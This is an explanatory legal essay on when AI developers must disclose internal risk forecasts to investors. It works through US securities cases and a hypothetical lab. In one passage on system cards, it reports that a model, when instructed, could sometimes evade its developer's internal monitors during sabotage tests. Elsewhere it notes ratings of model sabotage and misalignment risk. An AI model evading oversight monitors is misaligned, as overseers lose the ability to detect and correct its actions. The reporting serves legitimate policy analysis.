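# When AI developers must disclose their internal risk forecasts

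## What do AI developers forecast, and when does the law care?

An internal risk forecast is an AI developer's unpublished estimate of how likely a dangerous capability, a safeguard failure or a serious harm is, or how soon it will occur. The question of disclosure mainly concerns developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have said they will add safeguards as their models grow more dangerous, and they need forecasts to schedule that work. They also describe the same risks publicly to customers, investors and governments, and these descriptions can be more optimistic than the internal forecasts.

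US law has no single rule on whether a developer must disclose an internal risk forecast. Securities law, tort law (the law of civil wrongs), consumer protection law and a few new AI statutes each cover some cases. The answer depends largely on what the company has already said and to whom, and also on whether what it withheld is a fact, an opinion or a prediction.

### What developers try to predict

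Much of the forecasting concerns capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, written down in advance, at which a developer has said it will need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level of ability in an upcoming model, Astra. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reported that Astra met the threshold.

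Anthropic has written a forecast into one of its thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework that the company revised in July, sets a threshold for automated AI research that can be met in two ways. Either the models could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly stems from automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of models normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow about 81-fold. Because the policy says "or expect", the company's expectation is enough to satisfy that part of the test, even if it has observed nothing yet.

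Anthropic itself describes these predictions as rough. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in 2024 its methods could not show with confidence that a model was a safe distance below a threshold, so it used "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead. In a February 2026 entry, it adds that ruling out the automated-research threshold had come to require "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". A company may believe in good faith that such rough predictions are not worth publishing and still base decisions on them.

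Developers also have to predict whether their safeguards will be ready when a capability is. A safety shortfall is a gap between the safeguards a developer has and those it has said, or believes, it needs. OpenAI found one in August 2026. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its tightened security requirements, and later delayed parts of the model's development and release. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research group on AI governance. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.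 It publishes its safeguard plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments". On the roadmap's page, Anthropic (2026) logs what became of those goals, including an item on data retention that it took down in May after deciding not to set a new goal.

The hardest estimates are of the likelihood of harm itself, whether from someone using a model to kill on a large scale or from a model acting against its developer's wishes in ways nobody can correct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives an overall rating for each of four dangers. It rates the risk as "very low but not negligible" both for sabotage by the company's models and for their use in making known types of chemical and biological weapons. The rating is "very low" for automated research and low, "but with substantial uncertainty", for novel weapons. The summary gives no percentages,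 so a reader cannot tell whether "very low" means one in a hundred or one in a million, and two employees who agree on the words may have quite different numbers in mind.

A word like "low" can also combine a judgment about the risk with one about how certain the company is of its arguments. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic's arguments on misalignment (models acting on aims their developer would reject) in the August edition led to a rating of "very low". The company settled on "low" because it had become less certain of those arguments.

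### What the public sees

Developers set out their thinking on risk in safety frameworks, which are standing policies, and in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports on its models as a whole. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), a policy proposal, would have developers publish all three kinds of document, with a risk report at least every six months.

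The frameworks contain few numbers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%; the median was 18%. The scores measure companies' written frameworks, not their practices, and predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words that nobody can measure, such as "severe". An outsider who obtained a company's private forecast would therefore struggle to show that it contradicted such vague commitments.

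System cards are more concrete, and they can contain bad news. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the system card for Astra's release, reports that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. But these findings come from tests of a finished model and don't show what OpenAI expects of the next one.

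Risk reports come closer to the private view because they cover some models that the public cannot use. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic revealed a system more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. But Mowshowitz noted that the misalignment section covered only the risks of present models, and wished that Anthropic had projected the risks of future ones. Anthropic had included a section on extrapolating to future models in a separate risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, so practice varies even within one company.

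The public can tell that some of the withheld material exists. Under its policy, Anthropic may redact a risk report to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, privacy, or public safety. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. The February report's table of contents has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]". A few outsiders see more than the public does. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, as an independent evaluator, a version of the report with five passages that the public text lacks, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

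Reporting is less clearly defined for models that a company uses only in-house. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on models that developers use for their own research. They recommend giving the public high-level summaries and sending the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties.

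OpenAI's August notice about Astra is the closest thing in these documents to a risk forecast published while the outcome was still uncertain. It included no probability and no date by which the company expected to know the outcome.

### Fact, opinion and forecast

The law treats statements of fact, opinions and forecasts differently, and *Path to Astra* contains all three. OpenAI made a statement of fact when it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into disallowed cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company gave an opinion when it wrote that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It made a mild forecast when it said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction for users at launch than it ultimately intended.

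In *Omnicare*, a case about the registration statements that companies file before selling securities to the public, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong, since an opinion, unlike a statement of fact, does not express certainty. But every opinion asserts that the speaker holds it, so an executive who writes "we believe our safeguards will suffice" while believing the opposite has misstated a fact about what they believe.

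Congress treats forecasts separately. The U.S. Code's definition of a "forward-looking statement" includes financial projections and management's plans and objectives for future operations. Some of these statements fall under a safe harbor, a rule that shields the speaker from liability if certain conditions are met. The safe harbor applies to forecasts that a company has made public. If an internal forecast gives an event a 40% chance, no single outcome can prove it wrong, because such an event should happen some of the time and not the rest. But a plaintiff may be able to use a document to prove that the company's forecasters wrote down "40%" on a particular day.

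The categories also depend on one another. In February Anthropic listed real-time filters among the protections behind its rating for known biological weapons. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company later found that the filters had not covered those chats and corrected the February document. So an opinion about risk had rested in part on a mistaken fact. After a review of the chats found no clearly concerning misuse, Anthropic gave a new opinion that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. It added that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That is an estimate of safeguard failure, but it concerns the present state of systems nobody has checked, so a court could reasonably class it as an opinion rather than a forecast.

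### The default rule and what displaces it

A company has no general duty to reveal what it knows. The leading recent case on disclosure to investors is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored a high-sulfur fuel oil, but its offering documents did not discuss a coming international cap on sulfur in shipping fuel. When it later announced a drop in contracted storage, its share price fell 41%. The Court held unanimously that a pure omission, meaning complete silence on a subject, does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main federal rule against securities fraud. Similarly, under tort law, a person who merely knows that someone else faces physical danger ordinarily has no duty to warn them.

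The Court distinguished silence from half-truths, which it described as "representations that state the truth only so far as it goes". A company that talks about a subject must include whatever important facts its listeners need to avoid being misled. For example, a company can stay silent about its safeguards, but if it praises them, it may have to mention the doubts about them too.

In tort, a company can have a duty even if it has said nothing, provided it created the danger or has a special relationship with the person at risk or the person likely to do the harm. A passer-by who notices a damaged bridge may legally walk on, but the contractor who damaged it may not. An AI developer seems more like the contractor, since the model would not exist without it. But the comparison is imperfect, because the harm may come through a stranger's crime, and the dangerous model may not exist yet when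 the developer makes the forecast.

A statute can also require disclosure outright. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 creates liability for leaving required facts out of a registration statement. New state laws on AI directly cover some risk assessments. Charnock and colleagues note that California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

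Laws of that kind address a complaint made in June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that the companies held substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities, the adequacy of their protections and the level of risk. The companies had "only weak obligations" to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The signers also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct, so they don't cover reports of a danger that a company may lawfully keep quiet about. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns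 with the board, regulators and an independent body. Anthropic now commits not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. This commitment protects employees who speak up, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to see the company's forecasts.

### Lab A

Lab A is a hypothetical AI company. Its forecasters estimate a 40% chance that its next model will be able to break into well-defended networks unaided before the safeguards are ready. Lab A states on its website that safeguards will be in place before any such model exists. It is raising money from investors and selling to businesses.

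The forecast does not flatly contradict the website, because the forecasters themselves think the public statement is more likely than not to hold. The other 60% covers the cases in which the safeguards come first and those in which the next model never gains the ability. But the website gives no sign of doubt, and a reader would take "will be in place" to mean a probability much higher than 60%.

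It is also unclear whether the sentence on Lab A's website is a promise or a forecast. If Lab A can halt training until its safeguards are ready, the sentence is a promise about its own conduct, close to the pause that Anthropic first committed to, and the 40% is roughly the chance that Lab A will break it. But the ability might appear during training, before anyone has tested for it. Lab A would then not fully control the order of events, and the sentence would be a forecast stated as a certainty. OpenAI's doubts about Astra, for example, came from evaluations of a model that already existed.

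Investors could use Lab A's forecast to decide whether to buy a stake in a company that may have to delay its next product or be held responsible for a disaster. Business customers could use it to decide whether to rely on Lab A's safety assurances. The operators of the networks at risk also have reason to want it, but they may have bought nothing from Lab A and never seen its website, so any claim they made would have to rest mainly on the danger itself.

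## Must a company tell investors about a forecast it has kept to itself?

Under US securities law, a company usually doesn't have to disclose an internal forecast if it has said nothing on the subject. The main exceptions arise when the company files certain documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or trades in its own shares. Even then, courts have been more willing to require disclosure of the facts behind a forecast than of the forecast itself.

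### Why silence is not fraud

Most private lawsuits for securities fraud rely on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote to implement Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Part (b) of the rule prohibits untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make the "statements made" misleading. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably weigh it in deciding what to do. An investor who sues must also prove scienter, meaning that the defendant intended to deceive or, in most courts, was severely reckless.

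The Supreme Court considered when a person must disclose what he knows in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), a criminal case. Vincent Chiarella worked for a financial printer and handled documents for planned takeovers. The printer's clients had concealed the names of the target companies, but Chiarella deduced them, bought shares before the announcements and made about $30,000. The Court overturned his conviction because he had no relationship of trust with the people who sold him their shares, and having valuable information did not by itself oblige him to share it.

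The Supreme Court stated the rule in footnote 17 of *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988): "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5." That left open whether investors can sue under the rule when an SEC regulation requires a company to disclose information and the company stays silent. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, allowed such suits, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, did not.

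In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court resolved the disagreement when it decided *Macquarie*, the case about the company that stored high-sulfur fuel oil. The Court held that even when a regulation requires disclosure, an investor suing under Rule 10b-5(b) must point to a statement that the omission made misleading.

Moab, the investor in that case, argued that investors know companies must report certain trends in their filings, so a filing that omits the sulfur cap implies there is nothing to report. A careful reader may plausibly read a legally required document this way. But the Court answered that Moab's argument would turn every omission of a required fact into a half-truth, and that the rule applies only when an omission makes an actual statement misleading.

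*Macquarie* leaves companies a good deal of control over what they must disclose. A Washington Legal Foundation brief (2017) on the same question in an earlier case quoted the Court's remark that companies can limit their disclosure duties "by controlling what they say to the market". But the SEC can still take action against a company that omits information SEC regulations require. The Court also declined to decide whether parts (a) and (c) of Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices, can apply to pure omissions.

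### What a registration statement must contain

Unlike Rule 10b-5(b), Section 11 of the Securities Act creates liability for pure omissions, if the missing fact had to be in the registration statement. The Court relied on this contrast in *Macquarie*, noting that Congress wrote this liability into Section 11 but that neither Congress nor the SEC used similar words in Section 10(b) or Rule 10b-5.

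Section 11 is also easier for investors to use because they don't have to prove scienter. The company is liable even for an honest omission, while the executives and directors who signed the document can avoid liability by proving they took due care. But an investor who complains of a pure omission still has to identify a rule that required the missing fact. Many of those rules are in the SEC's Regulation S-K, and two, Item 105 and Item 303, could apply to an internal risk forecast.

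Item 105, the *Risk factors* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers registration statements and annual reports. A company must discuss the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky" and explain concisely how each one affects it. The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, and it doesn't require probabilities. A developer could probably comply by explaining that a dangerous capability might arrive before the safeguards for it are ready, without revealing that its staff put the chance at, say, 40%.

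Item 303 covers management's discussion and analysis, the part of a company's filings in which executives explain the financial results. They must describe "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on sales, revenue or income. The SEC's *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021), the release that adopted the current wording, explains how to apply this test.

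Management first considers how likely an event is. If the event is likely, the company must disclose it when the effect on its results would reasonably be likely to be material. If the event is remote, the company can leave it out. If the event is neither likely nor remote, or management cannot assess its likelihood, management must assume it will happen and consider the consequences. The company must then disclose the event if the effect would reasonably be likely to be material and a reasonable investor would think that leaving it out significantly altered the overall picture.

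The SEC set no percentage at which an event stops being remote, but it said management's assessment must be objectively reasonable. A developer therefore can't avoid Item 303 merely by declining to estimate the odds of an event, because if it doesn't know them, it must consider what the consequences would be.

An internal forecast matters here mainly as evidence. It can show that the company knew of the uncertainty and did not consider it remote. But if the forecast never left the team that made it, it may not show that the uncertainty was "known", because the test depends on what management knew and assessed.

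Item 105 may change. In January 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins announced a comprehensive review of Regulation S-K, which he said elicits a great deal of immaterial information (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* reports that in February he recalled that regulators had expected two or three pages of risk factors when the SEC extended them to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. The section has since become one of the longest in an annual report.

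According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*, the US Chamber of Commerce wants a safe harbor for events that would affect most companies. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, replied that when companies share a risk, investors most need to know how exposed each company is and what it plans to do. The Chamber's safe harbor would not obviously protect a developer's forecast about its own next model. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a proposal published in November, would amend several parts of Regulation S-K but not Items 105 or 303.

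### Small chances of large losses

All of these rules depend on materiality, which is hard to judge for an event that may never happen. *Basic* is the leading case. Basic Inc. denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although by the second denial it was in talks with Combustion Engineering. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The trial judge found the talks immaterial because they were not "destined, with reasonable certainty" to lead to an agreement in principle. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that threshold and held that materiality depends on weighing the probability of the event against its likely magnitude for the company as a whole.

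The Court suggested judging the probability of a merger by signs of interest at the top of the company, such as board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a board paper that relies on the forecast, or a decision to delay a launch because of it.

Suppose a company's forecasters estimate a 2% chance of an accident that would destroy 60% of its value. The expected loss is 2% × 60% = 1.2% of that value, or $1.2 billion for a company worth $100 billion.

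Under *Basic*, courts judge materiality on all the facts rather than by applying this arithmetic as a formula, and no court has fixed the level at which an expected loss becomes material. A 40% chance of losing 3% of the company's value also has an expected loss of 1.2%, but an investor might worry much more about a 2% chance of losing 60%. The result also depends on what investors already believe. If they have assumed a 1% chance of the accident, learning that the company's own estimate is 2% should lower the share price by only about 0.6%. Both sides in a lawsuit would dispute the 2% and 60% estimates.

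Materiality measures a risk's importance to investors, and shareholders can't lose more than they invested. An accident that bankrupts the company therefore costs them the same whether it does $50 billion of damage to other people or $5 trillion. So a small chance of mass casualties could matter less under securities law than a likely delay to a profitable product.

The SEC rejected *Basic*'s test for Item 303, agreeing with critics that it could make companies disclose large but improbable events. It also noted that the Court had developed the test for a merger, whose probability, timing and effects may be easy to estimate. Those of an AI disaster are not. Because Item 303 doesn't use *Basic*'s test, a 2% chance of ruin could be material under *Basic* and still be too remote for Item 303 to require its disclosure.

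*Wielgos v. Commonwealth Edison Co* (Seventh Circuit, 1989) shows how a court can struggle to decide whether a company must disclose an unlikely event. In January 1984 a federal licensing board refused outright to license Commonwealth Edison's Byron 1 nuclear reactor, the first time it had done so to any applicant. The company's shares lost about a fifth of their value, or roughly $1 billion. Stanley Wielgos, who had bought 500 shares a few weeks earlier, complained that the company's filings had not mentioned that the application was before the board. The trial judge held that the proceeding was immaterial because an outright refusal had been so unlikely.

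On appeal, Judge Easterbrook agreed that reasonable investors don't want a list of everything that could go wrong. He also warned that "very improbable events may be material if the injury is great enough", and that such questions may need a trial. The court decided the claim on another ground, that the company had already disclosed what the rules required about its licenses. So the case doesn't establish that companies can ignore unlikely disasters.

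Evidence can also be material when it is too thin to support a confident probability. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors alleged that the maker of the cold remedy Zicam had not disclosed reports that some users lost their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few of them to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this as a general rule, reasoning that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor may too. The Court added that the mere existence of such reports is not enough to make them material, and that judges must look at their source, content and context. The company had publicly dismissed the reports as unfounded, so *Matrixx* was not a case of pure silence.

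On that reasoning, an AI developer could not treat a worrying test result as immaterial just because it came from a few trials. If a model has broken into a hardened network in two of ten attempts, its success rate is hard to estimate precisely, but investors might reasonably want to know that it can succeed at all.

### When an internal estimate can stay private

*Wielgos* also involved a conflict between a published estimate and a private one. Commonwealth Edison's filings put the cost of its two Byron reactors at $3.34 billion, an estimate from December 1982. By the time the company sold shares a year later, a team of its employees had produced a higher estimate. In January 1984 a company committee approved an increase of $330 million, about 10%.

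The Seventh Circuit ruled for the company. It held that a company can keep a tentative internal estimate private even if it conflicts with a published one. The exception is an internal estimate "so certain" that it shows the published number to be seriously misleading. Senior engineers and managers had not yet reviewed the new figure. The company had also warned in September that Byron 1 would probably be delayed by about three months, which would raise its cost. Analysts knew that the company increased its estimates every January. A safe harbor for forecasts also protected the published estimate as long as it had a reasonable basis.

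Easterbrook's reasoning was partly practical. Large companies revise their estimates all the time, and if they had to disclose every draft, they would have to stop selling shares until each internal argument was over. He thought even a completed estimate could stay private if the published one was reasonable.

The words "so certain" are hard to apply to a probability. A cost estimate becomes more certain as engineers check it, and eventually the company adopts it. An AI developer can adopt a forecast just as firmly, but an event forecast at 40% remains uncertain. A court might find the forecast certain enough to require disclosure if it asked how settled the estimate was, but it would probably let the developer keep the figure private if it asked whether the event itself was nearly sure to happen.

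The Ninth Circuit has been even less willing to require forecasts, and its rulings matter because many AI companies are based in California. VeriFone, a maker of payment-processing systems, first sold shares to the public at $16 in March 1990. In September, the shares fell to $7.63 after the company announced disappointing business in several markets. Investors alleged that before the sale VeriFone had known that growth was slowing and had projected weak revenue. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of their suit in *In re VeriFone Securities Litigation* (1993). It held that VeriFone did not have to disclose the forecast unless it had withheld "financial data or other existing facts" of the kind that forecasters use.

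The court relied on its earlier decision about Lyondell, a petrochemical company. Lyondell had shown its lender internal projections that were less favorable than its prospectus (the document that offers shares to investors), but the court still found no omission of a material fact. So a company that has shown a forecast to an outsider does not necessarily have to show it to shareholders.

Judge Reinhardt dissented in *VeriFone*, and he seems to have read the complaint more accurately than the majority did. The investors had alleged that sales growth "had slowed substantially" and that unit sales "had materially declined", which are claims about the past. The majority treated them as forecasts largely because people could use them to predict revenue, but investors use most financial facts that way.

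A similar argument failed in *Shaw v. Digital Equipment Corp.* (1996). Digital, a computer maker, raised $387.4 million from a share sale that began 11 days before the end of a quarter. Less than three weeks later, it announced an operating loss of more than $183 million, far worse than analysts had expected. The company argued that it could have had only forecasts of the loss until the quarter ended. The First Circuit disagreed, reasoning that information about sales and costs so far was a present fact, and that a company could not keep it private merely because later events might change the outcome.

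The court allowed the Section 11 claim to proceed because the investors alleged that the company had information pointing to an "extreme departure" from the results the public could have anticipated. It did not require companies to report every sign of a bad quarter. It also distinguished cases like *VeriFone*, in which the bad news came about six months after the share sale. When the gap is that long, a complaint about undisclosed facts may amount to a complaint that the company did not share its predictions.

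The law firm WilmerHale's *Securities Litigation Bulletin* describes a suit in which investors in the software company Computervision alleged that mid-quarter data had predicted bad results six weeks later. It compares such data to the intelligence intercepts before Pearl Harbor, in which a pattern may be visible only in hindsight. The First Circuit sided with Computervision in 1996, a few months after *Shaw*. Not all courts use the "extreme departure" test. In *Stadnick v. Vivint Solar* (2017), the Second Circuit preferred to ask whether the missing facts would have significantly altered the total mix of information available to investors.

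These cases suggest that an AI developer is more likely to have to disclose test results than predictions. If its current model broke into seven of ten test networks, that is a present fact. An estimate that the next model has a 40% chance of doing something worse is a forecast, and a court may consider it too remote to matter if that model is a year away. When a forecast rests mostly on judgment, there may be few underlying facts for investors to demand.

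Courts also distinguish facts about the company from facts about the world. *Wielgos* held that issuers must disclose firm-specific information but need not tell investors about the general hazards of their industry. The Seventh Circuit repeated this in 2004 in *Asher, Brian v. Baxter Int'l Inc*. The legal scholar Lawrence Cunningham objects in *"Firm-Specific" Information and the Federal Securities Laws* that this test comes from financial economics and departs radically from the established standards for a duty to disclose. If the test holds, a developer could keep quiet about its view that AI in general will soon make hacking easier, but it would have more trouble withholding an estimate about its own model and safeguards.

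### Companies that have not gone public

Rule 10b-5 applies to private companies because Section 10(b) covers the purchase or sale of "any security". The filing rules mostly do not apply to them. A private company that sells shares to a few large investors normally files no registration statement, so Section 11 does not apply, and it normally has no annual report in which Items 105 and 303 would require disclosure. Its investors have to ask for what they want to know, and they often negotiate written assurances. Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits misleading statements, and that includes misleading answers to investors' questions.

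A company that answers no questions may still face a claim if it trades in its own shares, because insiders with material private information must either disclose it or refrain from trading. The First Circuit noted in *Shaw* that courts treat a company as an insider when it buys or sells its own shares, and reasoned that a comparable rule should apply when it sells new ones to the public. It is less clear whether this extends to a private sale, because *Chiarella* based the duty on a relationship of trust, which a company has with its shareholders but may not have with a new investor negotiating at arm's length. After *Macquarie*, such a claim would also have to rely on parts (a) and (c) of Rule 10b-5, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether those parts cover pure omissions.

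Private companies sometimes let their staff sell shares too, either to outside investors or back to the company. If staff sell to outsiders, a hidden risk would hurt the buyers, and an employee who has seen the forecast could be personally liable as an insider for selling without disclosing it. If the company buys the shares while hiding bad news, the employees who sell benefit because they get more than the shares are worth.

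A forecast of a dangerous capability can be good news for investors. A model that can break into well-defended networks may also be the most capable and valuable one on the market. If the forecast would raise the share price, a company that buys shares from staff who haven't seen it is taking advantage of them, which the disclose-or-abstain rule exists to prevent.

SEC Rule 701 lets private companies pay staff in shares without registering the shares. If a company issues more than $10 million of them in twelve months, it must give the recipients financial statements and a description of the investment's risks. As with Item 105, the company can describe a risk without giving its own estimate of the probability.

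### Lab A, if it had said nothing

Suppose Lab A's forecasters had still reached their 40% forecast, but the company had never published its sentence about safeguards or discussed the subject with investors.

If Lab A is private and sells shares to a venture fund that asks no questions about safety, the fund probably has no claim under Rule 10b-5(b), because Lab A has made no statement that omitting the forecast would make misleading. The fund could argue that Lab A had to disclose the forecast or abstain from selling, but the law on this is unsettled. In practice, a fund about to invest a large sum would ask about safety, and Lab A would then have to either refuse to answer or answer without misleading the fund.

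If Lab A is already a public company, a 40% chance is hard to describe as remote. The effect on its finances depends on what it would do next. It might hold the model back and lose revenue, or release it and risk lawsuits and losing customers. If either outcome would cost 15% of the company's value, the expected loss is 6%, five times that of the accident with a 2% chance. Lab A would probably have to discuss the uncertainty under Item 303 and the risk under Item 105. If it did not, the SEC could act, but shareholders could not sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over the omission alone.

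Lab A would face the greatest legal risk if it made the same omission in the registration statement for its first public share sale. Investors could sue under Section 11 without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Their case would be stronger if the forecasters had relied on tests in which an early version of the next model had already broken into well-defended networks, because Lab A could not dismiss those results as predictions. Lab A could probably still meet its obligations by plainly describing the risk and any material test results, without disclosing the 40% estimate.

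## When does speaking to investors make silence about a forecast unlawful?

When a company talks to investors about its safeguards, the ban on half-truths covers its opinions and risk warnings as well as its statements of fact. Whether the company must then disclose an internal forecast depends mainly on how specific the public statement was and which executives knew about the forecast.

### How a true statement can mislead

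To prove a half-truth under Rule 10b-5(b), an investor must show what a reasonable investor would have understood from the company's statement, and that the company left out a material fact that makes this understanding wrong. In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court gave the example of a seller who mentions two possible new roads near a property but not a third that might cut through it. What the seller says is true, but it leads the buyer to think that only two roads are possible.

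An AI developer could mislead investors in the same way by reporting two kinds of attack that its safeguards stopped and leaving out a third that got through. Omitting a forecast is harder to challenge, because "our safeguards stopped these attacks" describes a past test, and a reasonable investor may not take it to mean anything about next year's model. But if the company says "our safeguards will keep pace with our models", a private forecast that they will fall behind contradicts that statement.

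Investors have begun to bring half-truth claims about AI. In 2026, a federal judge in New York allowed part of a suit against CVS Health to proceed on "actionable half-truths", according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. The investors allege that the company misrepresented the effects of its AI use and concealed how much of its profitability depended on that use.

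In *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*, Langevoort (2025) argues that many courts apply the doctrine too narrowly because they read words and sentences in isolation rather than as parts of a conversation. After a company files a report, its executives usually take questions from analysts, and share prices move in response to their answers and even their tone of voice. Lawyers who know how courts read single sentences can draft statements that are each accurate but misleading together. Langevoort compares this to a local who gives a stranger correct directions to a restaurant without mentioning that it is closed.

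Investors, unlike the stranger, know that a company has reasons to hide bad news. Langevoort concedes that a savvy reader wouldn't take corporate disclosures as the whole truth, but says investors often have no practical way to check what is missing. He even defends an argument like the one that failed in *Macquarie*, that leaving a known trend out of a required discussion of such trends misleads investors just as the list of two roads misleads the buyer. That argument is much weaker for a company's website, because nobody expects a website to include everything that worries the staff.

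### When "we believe" is not a defense

Companies often present claims about safety as opinions. For example, an AI developer might write "we believe our safeguards are adequate" in a registration statement, although its own safety team disagrees. In *Omnicare*, a pharmacy company that served nursing homes had said it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. The U.S. Supreme Court described three ways such an opinion can make a company liable under Section 11.

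The sentence is false if the people speaking for the company don't believe it. The team's disagreement doesn't prove disbelief, because executives can listen to objections and honestly reject them. An investor would need more evidence, such as a message in which the chief executive privately agreed with the team.

An opinion can also contain a false statement of fact. The Court imagined a chief executive who says she believes her company's TVs have the highest resolution "because we use a patented technology" that competitors lack. If the company doesn't use that technology, the statement is untrue however sincere she is. A developer might write that it believes its safeguards are adequate because outside testers failed to get past them. If one tester had succeeded, the developer could be liable even if it honestly thought the safeguards were adequate.

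The third way, omission, is the most relevant to internal forecasts. A reasonable investor may take an opinion to imply something about how the company formed it. For example, "we believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead if the company hadn't consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. The developer's statement could likewise mislead if nobody had tested the safeguards, or if the team that tested them had found them inadequate.

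The company doesn't have to disclose every doubt. The Court gave the example of a junior attorney who questions a practice that six senior colleagues have approved. Omitting that doubt wouldn't make the company's opinion misleading, even if the junior attorney later proved right, because investors understand that people weigh conflicting evidence before reaching an opinion. At a developer with hundreds of researchers, somebody will almost always think the safeguards are inadequate, so the company could hardly ever give an opinion if one undisclosed dissent made it misleading.

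But a court would consider who the dissenter was. One of Omnicare's attorneys had warned that a particular contract carried "a heightened risk" of liability, and the Supreme Court told the lower court to consider that attorney's status and expertise. A court might therefore give more weight to a single researcher who ran the only realistic tests than to several executives who never read the results.

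The opinion's wording and context matter too. The Court expects investors to read the hedges and disclaimers around it and to know the industry's customs. Investors also infer more from a precise opinion. The Court thought that "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" implies a more detailed investigation than a stated belief that there are enough to meet demand. By the same logic, a developer that publishes a 3% estimate of safeguard failure implies more analysis than one that calls its safeguards "adequate".

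Justice Scalia disagreed with the majority about omissions, arguing that people who rely on an expert's opinion also rely on the expert to decide how much investigation is enough. Under the majority's test, he warned, investors who lost money could always allege that a sincere belief rested on too little work. His objection has some force for AI, where experts have not settled how much testing is needed to call a safeguard adequate. The majority answered that a company can protect itself by disclosing the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative it is. For example, a developer that calls its safeguards adequate could add that some of the staff who assess them disagree.

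Langevoort notes that courts have also applied *Omnicare* to claims under Rule 10b-5, citing the Second Circuit's *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016). The drugmaker Sanofi had expressed optimism about winning approval for a treatment without disclosing that the US Food and Drug Administration had criticized the design of its trials. The court ruled for Sanofi, partly because sophisticated investors would know that such discussions with regulators are normal. An AI developer could make a similar argument about routine disagreements over safety, but the argument would be weaker if its own forecasting team had reached a firm conclusion.

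### Warnings about risks that have already begun

A company can mislead investors by warning in its risk factors that something "could" happen when it already has. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in *In re Alphabet* (2021). Investors alleged that Google had discovered a flaw that exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The court allowed the claim to proceed.

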